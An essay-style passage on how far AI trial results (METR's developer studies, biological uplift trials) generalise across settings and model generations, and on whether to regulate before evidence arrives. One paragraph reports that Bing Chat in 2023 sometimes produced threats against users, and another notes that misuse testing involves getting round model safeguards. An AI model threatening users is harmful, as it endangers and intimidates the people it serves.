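Allcott found the opposite using real trials. For Opower's letters, a trial from another utility predicted the local effect better than a non-experimental study at the same utility did. The letters change electricity use by only 1% or 2%, and ordinary differences between households or years can easily exceed that, so the bias in a simple comparison is large relative to the variation between sites. For migrants' pay, the bias is small relative to that variation. An official choosing between the two kinds of evidence needs a rough idea of both the bias and the variation between sites. A rule that always prefers trials, or always prefers local data,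 will sometimes be badly wrong.

A trial can also help officials correct a biased local estimate if it compares the measured effect with what participants believed the effect was. METR's early-2025 trial recorded both the developers' actual slowdown and the speed-up they thought they had achieved. An official whose survey shows local programmers reporting large time savings could use METR's estimate of the effect instead, or could keep the survey and reduce its estimate to allow for overconfidence. The second may be the better use of a trial on 16 developers, although overconfidence presumably varies between workplaces too.

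### Losses at scale

Programmes also tend to become less effective as they grow. Early adopters usually have the most to gain, as Opower's heavy energy users did, and expansion can provoke opposition that a pilot does not, as it did in Kenya. Larger projects in Vivalt's data had smaller effects. Nudges have also fallen short of expectations at scale, which *Scaling Nudges* (2025) seeks to explain by how motivated people already were and what they would have done without the nudge.

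Delivery often gets worse too. *Implementation Matters* reviews studies of targeted instruction, in which teachers group children by what they can do. Across the studies, between 8% and 90% of children or schools took up the programme, and adherence to its core principles ranged from 23% to 83%. A ministry that announces the same programme may get something quite different from what the best pilot delivered.

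*How Can Experiments Play a Greater Role in Public Policy?*, by the economist John List and his colleagues, makes 12 proposals based on an economic model of scaling. List's approach also includes testing the ideal programme alongside a cheaper version that a government could really run.

### What a trial proves

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2018) give a more general account of why trial results fail to carry over. They argue that a good trial proves that a treatment worked somewhere, but whether it will work elsewhere depends on "support factors", the other things that have to be in place. For example, a television left on overnight can burn a house down, but only if the wiring is faulty and there is something nearby to catch fire. The average effect in a trial depends on how many participants had the support factors, so a different population can have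 a different average even if the treatment works in the same way.

Repeating a trial does not by itself show that its result will continue to hold. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that learns over many mornings to expect food from the farmer, until he wrings its neck on Christmas morning. A randomised trial of the farmer's visits would have misled the chicken just as badly, because it would not have shown why he was feeding it.

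Knowing the causes can also justify confidence. Paying parents to send their children to school should work wherever families want money, don't much object to schooling, and live near a staffed school. Those conditions hold in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright take 29 estimates of the effect on attendance from AidGrade, and 25 are positive. The estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, so an official could be fairly sure that attendance would rise but would have little idea by how much.

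There is a good argument for studying how a pilot's result came about. When Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models had given Active Site's novices wrong advice about DNA fragments, they identified a missing support factor. An official can check whether a newer model gives the right advice without repeating eight weeks of laboratory work, which would not be possible with a success rate alone.

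Vivalt is less hopeful about explanations of this kind. In the discussion under *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show…*, an online post about her findings, she worries that small details of implementation may often outweigh what researchers know about causes, though she admits she lacks convincing evidence. She had found that even within Kenya, one result does not predict others very well. The economist Rachel Glennerster disagrees with her about how serious the problem is and doubts her way of measuring it.

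### The case against discounting everything

Some effects do generalise across settings. Vivalt's slides list three for which one study correctly predicts the direction of another's result at least 90% of the time: bed nets on malaria, cash transfers on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, the chance is barely above 50%. The reliable programmes need only a few things to go right, whereas a loan raises someone's income only if they find a good use for it, customers turn up, and other expenses don't use up the money. By the same reasoning, an official should be more willing to generalise from a finding that an AI model helps programmers fix a certain kind of bug than from a finding that it made a department more productive.

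Officials who discount trials must rely on something else, which may be worse. The interviewer who started the discussion of Vivalt's findings suggested relying more on everyday experience and general beliefs about how the world works, but conceded that these may not carry over between settings either. Vivalt thinks there isn't much alternative to running trials, even if each is less useful than people had hoped. A minister who dismisses a 1,000-person pilot as unrepresentative and then buys the software because a colleague likes it is relying on much weaker evidence than the pilot's limited results.

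When trials generalise poorly, officials know less than they thought, which can make the next trial more valuable. They may also need to discount positive results in particular, because selective publication inflates them and Vivalt reports some evidence that people change their minds more after seeing them.

### Which problems affect AI trials

Favourable selection is a serious problem for workplace pilots of AI, because keen departments come forward first, and so do the keen staff within them. Volunteers received about 70% of the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot licences, for example. But selection can also make AI look worse. METR's second trial lost developers who refused to do half their work without AI, and they were probably among the people it helped most. An official therefore needs to find out who stayed away before deciding whether to adjust a result up or down.

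The Kenyan problem, in which a different organisation takes charge, applies mainly to tools that researchers build themselves. The Center for Global Development suggests that the skill of the team adapting an AI tool might matter more than the choice of tool. A ministry that takes over a successful tutoring app without the engineers who kept fixing it could get much less from it. The Center also found that governments were involved in 10.7% of registered AI trials, compared with 14.1% of all registered trials. An encouraging exception is an eight-week trial of AI-guided learning with over 1,700 mathematics students in Sierra Leone, which had the education ministry's support and raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations. But the organisation Fab AI ran it with Google DeepMind, so the ministry still doesn't know what its own staff would achieve.

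This matters less for commercial chatbots, which work the same way for a ministry as for a research team. Software also copies perfectly, so the thousandth user gets the same model as the first, whereas a country hiring 18,000 teachers may run short of good ones. Even so, AI results may vary from place to place. Opower's letters were almost identical everywhere, but their effects still varied fivefold. The people and their circumstances differed, as they will with AI. Pilots may also come with training and technical help that a department can't afford for everyone.

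Even the comparison group varies more in AI trials than in most others. The Center for Global Development points out that people without the trial's AI tool may be quietly using another one. The measured gain therefore depends on how widely people already use AI in that workplace or country, and it can shrink even if the tool gets no worse.

Selective publication is probably a bigger concern for AI companies' success stories and small academic studies than for the trials most prominent in policy debates. METR, Active Site and the trade department all published disappointing results. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a company may even have more incentive to publish a null result than a positive one, since it has little to gain from announcing that its model helps people make weapons.

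Discounting also applies to reassuring results, which matters a great deal for biological risk. The official in the earlier example expected LLMs to add 15 percentage points to novices' success rate, with a standard deviation of 10. Taking Active Site's result at face value cut that estimate to less than one point and made a true gain of 15 points almost impossible. But if the effect varies between groups of novices and laboratories with a standard deviation of only 5 points (nobody has measured the real figure), the official's best guess for a new setting is a gain of about 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. The chance of a gain of 15 points or more is then about one in 20, which may be too high for an official to relax safeguards, even though the trial's organisers did nothing wrong.

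## The case that results expire with the model tested

A trial may come from an office and organisation similar to an official's own and still be out of date. Some researchers worry more about a trial's age than about where it was run, because AI companies replace their models so quickly.

### How evidence ages in other fields

Medical evidence tends to last for years. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, covering trials of drugs, devices and procedures. They counted a review as out of date once newer evidence changed the statistical significance of a main result, changed its size by at least half, or gave doctors another reason to act differently, such as a newly discovered harm. The median review lasted five and a half years, but 23% were out of date within two years of publication, and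 7% were already out of date when published.

Slow publishing partly explains why the medical reviews went out of date. A year after publication, 15% of them were out of date, compared with only 4% a year after the reviewers had stopped searching for trials. Reviews whose trials disagreed with one another went out of date about twice as fast as the rest. But reviews went out of date mostly because researchers were learning more about treatments that stayed the same. A newer AI trial usually tests a different product, so it doesn't correct earlier trials the way a newer trial of an old drug does.

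Results can also depend on the year. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, estimated what farmers in India and northern Ghana earned from the money they spent at planting time, on things like ploughing and fertiliser. The same spending paid off very differently in wet and dry years. Suppose the return in a year with rainfall *r* is *b* + *a*(*r* − *r̄*), where *r̄* is average rainfall, *b* is the average return and *a* is how strongly the return depends on rain. A researcher who measures a single year's return perfectly will come within *d* of the average with probability

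$$P\left(|r-\bar r|\le \frac{d}{|a|}\right)$$

Adding more farmers to the study doesn't improve this. Rosenzweig and Udry estimate only a 5% chance of coming within 30 percentage points of the average return in both countries. They found similar swings in small-business profits in Sri Lanka, which varied with the season, and in the value of schooling in Indonesian cities, which varied with the oil price and the exchange rate. They also cite research suggesting that the estimated effects of a well-known deworming trial may be up to twice what they would have been in a year of typical rainfall, because worms were unusually common at the time.

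The effect of AI is subject to drift, meaning that it changes after a trial as models, tools and users change. Rainfall has a stable average, so trials from several years can together give a good estimate of it. AI models, however, do not return to what they were in 2024, so an average over several years may not describe any of those years.

The political scientist Kevin Munger has written about how people behave online, which drifts in much the same way. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for how well a finding holds at a later time, and points out that anyone who applies a finding is applying it to the future. Researchers applying a result from one town to another can adjust for differences in age or income if the first town had some people of every kind who live in the second. This condition can fail when a result is applied to the future, which may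 contain things that nobody could have measured earlier. For example, no study of government censorship from before the mid-2000s could include the effect of smartphones. Munger argues that once enough people had internet access and phones with cameras, censorship no longer guaranteed a regime favourable coverage.

Munger thinks social scientists used to learn things faster than their findings went out of date, but that this is no longer true of research on the internet. Academics go through grant applications, fieldwork, rejections and revisions while the websites and their users keep changing. He recommends repeating studies often and doing more plain description, such as regular surveys of who uses which technology, because a survey is far cheaper to keep up to date than an experiment.

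Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, reply that Munger may be too pessimistic, since researchers can use theory and knowledge of causes to apply findings to later periods. Munger also calls theory the best guide to new settings, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. In a newer preprint, which Rubin describes in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?*, Munger proposes classifying experiments partly by how fast researchers can run them compared with how fast the subject changes.

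### Trials that take longer than a model generation

The average AI trial is planned to last through more than three model generations, according to a count the Center for Global Development published in August 2026. The count covered two registries where economists record their studies, usually in advance. The 741 AI trials with usable dates had an average planned length of 11.3 months, while a model generation, measured by the average gap between announcements of leading companies' flagship models, lasted less than four months. AI trials were also on track to make up nearly one in five new registrations in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier.

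This figure makes some trials look more outdated than they are. The Center searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition" as well as the names of chatbots, and a new chatbot may make no difference to a trial of older software. The figure also understates the problem for other trials, because the planned dates don't include the months that researchers then spend on analysis and publication.

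Researchers whose trial spans three generations of models can keep everyone on the original model, which gives a clean estimate for a product that nobody would now choose. Or they can let participants move to each new model as it appears, but then the result averages several products, and people who joined early had a different treatment from people who joined late. The Center also points out that tools researchers build themselves can be overtaken by general products. A team of economists may spend a year testing an app that advises farmers, and in the meantime an AI company may release a general chatbot that does the job better. The Center's worst case is a wave of one-off projects in poorer countries whose results are out of date before anyone can read them.

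### METR's two developer trials

METR's early-2025 trial was about as current as a trial can be. The developers mostly used the best models then available and finished in June, and METR published the results in July. Goedecke praised the trial for this in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* and complained that a depressing number of studies and articles still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5.

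On average, the 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. One developer, Domenic Denicola, was working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long they would take before a coin flip decided which ones could involve AI, so the tools could not influence which tasks counted. The 19% slowdown is adjusted for predicted difficulty, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, it was 34%.

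Becker and colleagues also studied screen recordings to find out where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The team considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
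- They already knew the code very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The second trial was much bigger, covering 143 projects and more than 800 tasks, but its results were still uncertain. METR estimated that AI saved returning developers 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% saving, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result on its own shows that AI saved time.

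The evidence that something had changed since the spring is a little stronger. If chance were the only source of error and AI's effect had stayed the same, a swing as large as the one from +19% to −18% would happen only about 2% of the time. But the ten people who came back may not have been typical of the original 16. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who took part and which tasks they submitted.

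METR's conversations with the developers led it to think AI was probably speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considered the trial only very weak evidence of how much more. The early-2025 estimate was out of date within months, and METR could not replace it by running a similar experiment with more people.

### Models, tools and skills

Several things changed between METR's trials, probably at different speeds, and the most obvious was the models. Two of the five likely reasons for the slowdown depend heavily on the model: the AI's unreliability and its lack of unwritten project knowledge. In 2025, Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of these tasks right but would leave out documentation or tests. They warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

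The tools around the models changed too. In the first trial, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that could edit files and run commands. During 2025, more open-source developers took up Claude Code and Codex, agents that can work for some time while the developer does something else. This made METR's main measurement less meaningful, because developers who switched to an unrelated task while the agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Better tools can also improve an existing model's performance, so a trial's result can go out of date even if no company releases a new model.

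Users' skill probably mattered less in the first trial than critics might assume. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those with experience of it slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Skill with agents may be different, since it includes knowing which work to hand over. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they had started choosing tasks that suited AI. A developer who does this may save a lot of time on work that isn't very important, so the time saved on each task becomes a poorer guide to the tool's value.

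### The loss of an unaided comparison group

Every trial that compares working with AI to working without it needs people who will go without, and METR found them increasingly hard to recruit and keep. One developer in the second trial said that doing too much the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

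Withheld tasks can make AI look much less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time unaided, and AI would cut the time by 10% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. Across all ten, AI saves 25%. If the developer withholds those three because they would be the most painful to do without AI, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. The coin flip can't correct this because it applies only to submitted tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this pattern in METR's data. AI sped up tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would be substantially shorter with AI. The gains on withheld tasks may well have been larger still, but nobody measured them.

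Paying people to go without AI could become expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR asked what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries. It also expects trials to cost more as the extra work of doing a task without AI grows. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole trial would stop them from withholding individual tasks. However, even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. For its November 2026 pilot, METR compared two AI models instead.

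Even a willing comparison group might not represent what would happen without AI. In a study of engineers' AI-assisted coding, Epoch AI points out that people without AI would build less, or build something different, rather than reproduce the same work by hand. The Center for Global Development likens a trial whose comparison group is quietly using AI to randomising internet access in a country where people are rapidly getting online anyway.

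The loss of an unaided group matters less for some policy decisions than for others. If a department's programmers already use AI and it is deciding whether to pay for a better tool, a comparison with no AI would overstate what it stands to gain. But a minister who wants to know how much AI has added to the economy, or how many more people could make a weapon because of it, still needs the unaided comparison. For biological weapons, researchers may be able to keep an unaided group for longer, because they can recruit novices and block AI on their laptops, as Active Site did in 2025.

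Researchers have turned to other methods in the meantime. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but total output did not rise to match. For AI agents, the obstacle was the time people needed to review the code. Comparing early with late adopters doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but firms choose when to adopt, and the comparison becomes harder once nearly every firm has adopted.

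METR moved further from its original method when it examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The assessment is much more recent than METR's developer trials, but outsiders can check far less of it.

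### How people went on quoting the 19%

When METR announced its first result in July 2025, it called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting" (quoted in Tsai, *Study on AI Coding Tools*, 2025). Headlines soon left out those limits on period and setting, as in The Star's *AI is slowing down (not speeding up) software developers, study finds* (2025). ITPro's headline, *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?*, was similarly sweeping, but the article included the snapshot warning.

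News outlets were still reporting the 19% slowdown from METR's first trial long after the tools had changed. In January 2026, five months into METR's second trial, the investor news service Benzinga ran the first result as a new story, *AI Tools May Slow Experienced Developers Instead Of Boosting Productivity* (2026). In July 2026, when the figure was a year old, the Chinese portal Sina ran *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), or "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". That headline was also slightly wrong, because developers whose tasks take 19% longer do about 16% less work per hour.

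People also misread METR's February 2026 update. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected people who claimed that the new trial proved an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, made the opposite mistake and reported that the original developers' result was "essentially unchanged". The reviewers had apparently read −18% as another slowdown of about the same size, when it was a reduction in the time taken. One blogger remembered the 2025 result being widely discussed but came across the update only later, in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026).

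Nobody seems to have counted how often people quote the first trial without the second, but Vonk (2026), in *What AI code costs you after it is written*, also found that the first trial's well-known figure rarely appears with the update. Part of the reason may be that a surprising figure with a narrow meaning is easier to repeat than an update published with a warning against relying on it. An official who looked only for a newer number would have found −18%, which METR did not consider reliable.

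### What the first trial still shows

Defenders of the 2025 trial can reply that its result has not expired. Early-2025 tools slowed these 16 developers on the projects studied, and no later model can change that. The result also remains useful for historical questions, such as whether benchmark scores and expert forecasts were a good guide to AI's practical value at the time. It becomes misleading when someone cites it as a finding about current tools.

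How quickly a result goes out of date also depends on what the trial found. The next release may overturn a finding that a model can't help with a task, but a finding that a model can do something usually holds for later models. A measured benefit is less secure than a demonstrated ability because it can shrink as the comparison group gets better AI of its own.

The explanation for a trial's result might stay useful longer than the estimate itself. Becker and colleagues found that developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and suggested that AI could help a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code. The second trial gives this idea little support. Its new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, but their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. Both estimates are too uncertain and too distorted by withheld tasks to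 refute the idea, but officials shouldn't treat an explanation as settled just because it seems likely to outlast the estimate.

The lesson people most often draw from the first trial is about self-assessment. The developers had expected AI to cut their task time by 24%, and after weeks of experience they still put the saving at 20%, about 40 percentage points from the truth. They forecast how long each task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but misjudged the difference AI made. Vonk considers this lesson the honest use of the study and concludes that developers can't reliably judge their own speed in either direction. The trial directly supports that conclusion in only one direction, since on average the developers erred towards thinking AI had helped.

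Officials have good reason to remember this when they read surveys. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed, so both results can be right. But METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew about the earlier trial.

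It's harder to say how much to discount such reports. METR knows of no other study that has collected both survey and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. Gains are generally bigger in surveys than in experiments, but most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. The difference may be partly exaggeration and partly real progress in AI.

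Suppose an official uses the 2025 trial to correct the threefold speed-up. Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. If people still overestimate their time savings by 40 percentage points, the true saving is 27%, which makes them about 1.4 times as fast. But the 2025 result also fits a rule that tasks done with AI take about one and a half times as long as people think. By that rule, people are twice as fast. The trial cannot show which rule is right, or whether developers who have since spent months working with agents still misjudge their speed by as much.

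## The dispute over acting before trial evidence arrives

Companies replace AI models so quickly that an official who waits for a good, current trial may never act, or may act only after the harm has happened. Acting without one risks imposing an expensive rule against a danger that turns out not to exist. People who work on AI policy disagree about which mistake is worse.

### The case for strong evidence first

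The disagreement was especially public in California in 2024, during the debate on SB 1047, a bill to place safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Its supporters wanted to prevent disasters that had not yet happened. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California objected to regulating on that basis. In an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, criticised the bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and worried about American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for risk management "rooted in science and fact". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the letter and Newsom's veto message, along with several similar statements, to argue against them.

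One of those statements comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He wanted governments to depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against.

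These writers have good reasons for caution. Companies start paying to comply with a rule as soon as it takes effect, even though the harm it is meant to prevent may never occur. Rules can also be based on forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A government that relied on expert forecasts in early 2025 would have prepared for far more novices to succeed than Active Site later found. Governments rarely amend laws as fast as companies release models, so a rule written for one generation of AI can go out of date just as a trial can. According to the OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025), slow regulatory change may hold back the development and use of new technology.

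Few of these critics reject precaution altogether. Lofgren and her colleagues agreed that the risks might justify it, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask policymakers to meet a high standard of evidence if they pursue "highly committal policy". A government could accept that standard and still require companies to report accidents, because a reporting duty commits it to very little.

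### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable but argue that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies would rather not discuss. Soon after Microsoft announced its assistant Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes produced threats against them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the decisions that had led to it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

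A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are very weak evidence of safety, because even if one flight in ten ended in disaster, nine in a row would go well about 39% of the time.

Companies also have a legal reason not to look for danger. Lawyers commonly advise them against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. A company that runs an uplift trial and finds a serious danger has created evidence against itself. If governments refuse to regulate until such evidence appears, the prospect of regulation gives companies a second reason not to produce it.

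Casper and colleagues also argue from history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco. In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both statements, unattributed, beside an unattributed extract from the SB 1047 letter and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, who helped British American Tobacco play down the dangers of smoking when he was its head of research. After he broke with the company, he called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

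The tobacco comparison is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence and what they stand to gain. Casper and colleagues point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to technology companies. But people who sincerely want more evidence will use much the same words as people who want delay. The cases also differ, because by 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas much of the evidence on catastrophic misuse of AI does not exist yet. Damage to the ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted it before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to look.

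Casper and colleagues also use only historical cases in which the warnings proved right. An official would need to know how often early warnings have been wrong, and what governments spent responding to them, before concluding that early action is usually worthwhile.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' proposal doesn't depend much on the history. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would supply the missing evidence.

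Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. For example, governments could set up institutes to test AI systems, and require developers to register their most capable models, assess the risks, allow independent experts to assess them too, and report serious incidents. The researchers also checked the progress of six countries and the EU as of February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals. The UK and the US had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety. None of them had fully adopted a requirement for independent risk assessments. State laws in New York and California have since added reporting duties.

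Critics might say that 15 sets of requirements would overburden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to meet the most demanding ones, such as assessing risks before release. They call the cost of some unnecessary registration forms "practically negligible" next to the risks. That is plausible for registration, but they don't measure the cost, and an independent assessment could be a much bigger burden for a small company than for Google DeepMind. They also answer the worry that information gathered now will lead to heavier regulation later. If it does, they say, it will be because the information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

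A reporting duty produces useful evidence only if it specifies what the reports must contain. A law that asked only for "an assessment" could produce many more reports that omit basic details, such as how much time participants had.

Regulators who wait for others to bring evidence also depend on who chooses to write in. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on possible federal AI rules in the US, found that commenters differed widely in how much evidence they brought and what type. It also found that many acted as honest brokers, so officials needn't assume every submission is lobbying.

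### The evidence dilemma and the proposals in *Science*

The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence an "evidence dilemma". AI is becoming more capable quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *The AI evidence dilemma*, a newsletter article from One Giant Leap about the 2026 edition, describes the choice as a balancing act in which perfect evidence isn't always available in time. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that edition, published on 3 February. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out.

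Bommasani and 19 co-authors did make recommendations in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They still wanted evidence to guide policy, but they had moved a long way towards Casper and colleagues' position. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty, and they listed several of their own ties to companies. They also wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence:

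- Governments should encourage testing before a model's release, and testers should disclose how much time and access they had, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish bad news.
- Developers should have to tell governments, and especially the public, more about their safety practices.
- Governments should monitor the harm that AI does once people are using it.
- The law should protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Testing for misuse often involves getting round a model's safeguards, which breaks many companies' terms of service.

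They also recommended strengthening defences that would be useful with or without AI. Weak cybersecurity is already a problem, so a government can justify improving it without waiting for trials to show how much AI helps hackers. The same reasoning applies to checks by companies that sell the biological materials an attacker would need.

The *Science* article also favours "if-then" protocols, in which people agree in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. A health ministry might announce that if novices with a new model finish a laboratory task at three times the unaided rate, developers of similar models must keep their biology filters switched on. Someone who thinks this will never happen gives up little by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year gets a response that is ready to use. The protocol also needs a default for cases where nobody runs an adequate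 trial. Otherwise opponents of the rule could block it by making sure nobody funds one.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a safeguard costs *C*. Without it, there is a probability *p* of a loss *L*, which the safeguard would prevent. Acting costs *C* for certain, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. An official who wants the lower average cost should therefore act when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

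The ratio *C*/*L* is the decision threshold. If a safeguard costs £50 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion, the threshold is 5%.

Suppose a trial finds no sign of the danger, and an official who put the probability at 20% lowers it to 10%. The expected loss falls from £200 million to £100 million, still twice the cost of the safeguard, so the null result doesn't change the decision. A colleague who moves from 8% to 4% should drop the safeguard, because the expected loss is now £40 million, less than the safeguard costs. Both officials learned about the same amount from the trial, because each treated a null result as slightly more than twice as likely if the danger is not real as if it is. To bring the first official down to 5%, that ratio would have to be nearly five.

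Few safeguards work perfectly. If this one prevents only half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. The first official is then exactly at the threshold after the trial, and the colleague would not have acted even before the trial.

This arithmetic shows why the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. A highly committal policy has a large *C*, so it needs a high *p*, as Bommasani and his co-authors say. Registering a model has a small *C*, so it can make sense at a very low *p*, as Casper and colleagues say. Registration alone doesn't prevent a disaster, so its value depends on whether anyone would act on the information. The two camps still disagree mainly about how much particular rules cost and how large the losses could be.

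Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *p*. But an official often needs to know only whether it is above or below the threshold. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave very different estimates of the outbreak risk, but at least three-quarters of them put it too low to justify a measure with a threshold of 5%.

The objection is stronger when *L* is enormous, because *C*/*L* becomes so small that almost any guess at *p* exceeds it, and the rule can justify nearly any safeguard. An official can guard against this by asking what else the money could do. The same £50 million might prevent more deaths if the government spent it on ordinary pandemic preparedness.

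### Reversibility, delay and further tests

The simple rule assumes that the official must decide once and for all. More often the choice is between acting now and waiting for a trial. Suppose a trial will report in a year and will settle the matter completely. If the danger is real, an official who waits will suffer some share *d* of the loss in the meantime and then have to pay for the safeguard anyway. If the danger is not real, the official pays nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore *p*(*dL* + *C*), and acting at once is better only when

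$$p > \frac{C}{dL+C}$$

provided that the safeguard would still be worth buying a year later.

If the safeguard still costs £50 million and the loss is still £1 billion, but a tenth of the loss is likely to come before the trial results arrive, the threshold for acting now rises from 5% to 33%. The official who sees a 20% chance that the danger is real should therefore wait. If half of the loss is likely to come before the results, the threshold is only 9%, and the same official should act now.

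That calculation applies when the government must commit a safeguard's full cost at the start. Many measures are easier to cancel. For example, the government could start now, spend only £5 million before the trial result arrives, and stop if the result is reassuring. The table gives the lowest probability at which acting at once is worthwhile in each case.

| Share of the loss that would come before the trial reports | Permanent safeguard | Safeguard the government can cancel |
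|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |

The case for waiting is strongest when a rule is hard to undo and little harm is likely in the meantime. The SB 1047 critics' demand for strong evidence makes much more sense in those conditions than for a temporary measure against a harm that could come soon.

Real trials are less decisive than the imaginary one, especially if the company has since replaced the model, so the case for waiting is weaker. The threshold for a permanent safeguard then falls back towards the original 5%.

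Waiting for trial evidence can also remove the choice to act, as when a company publishes a model's weights before a trial shows that the model is dangerous. Delaying the release by three months has drawbacks, particularly for researchers who would have used the weights, but it preserves the choice of whether to publish, which immediate release would remove.

The chance to test again also matters after a null result. An official who drops a safeguard at a 4% risk is in a much better position if someone will test the next model in six months and the government can quickly restore the safeguard. If restoring it would take two years of legislation, the official might reasonably keep it even at 4%, because the next model could push the risk above 5% long before legislators could restore it.

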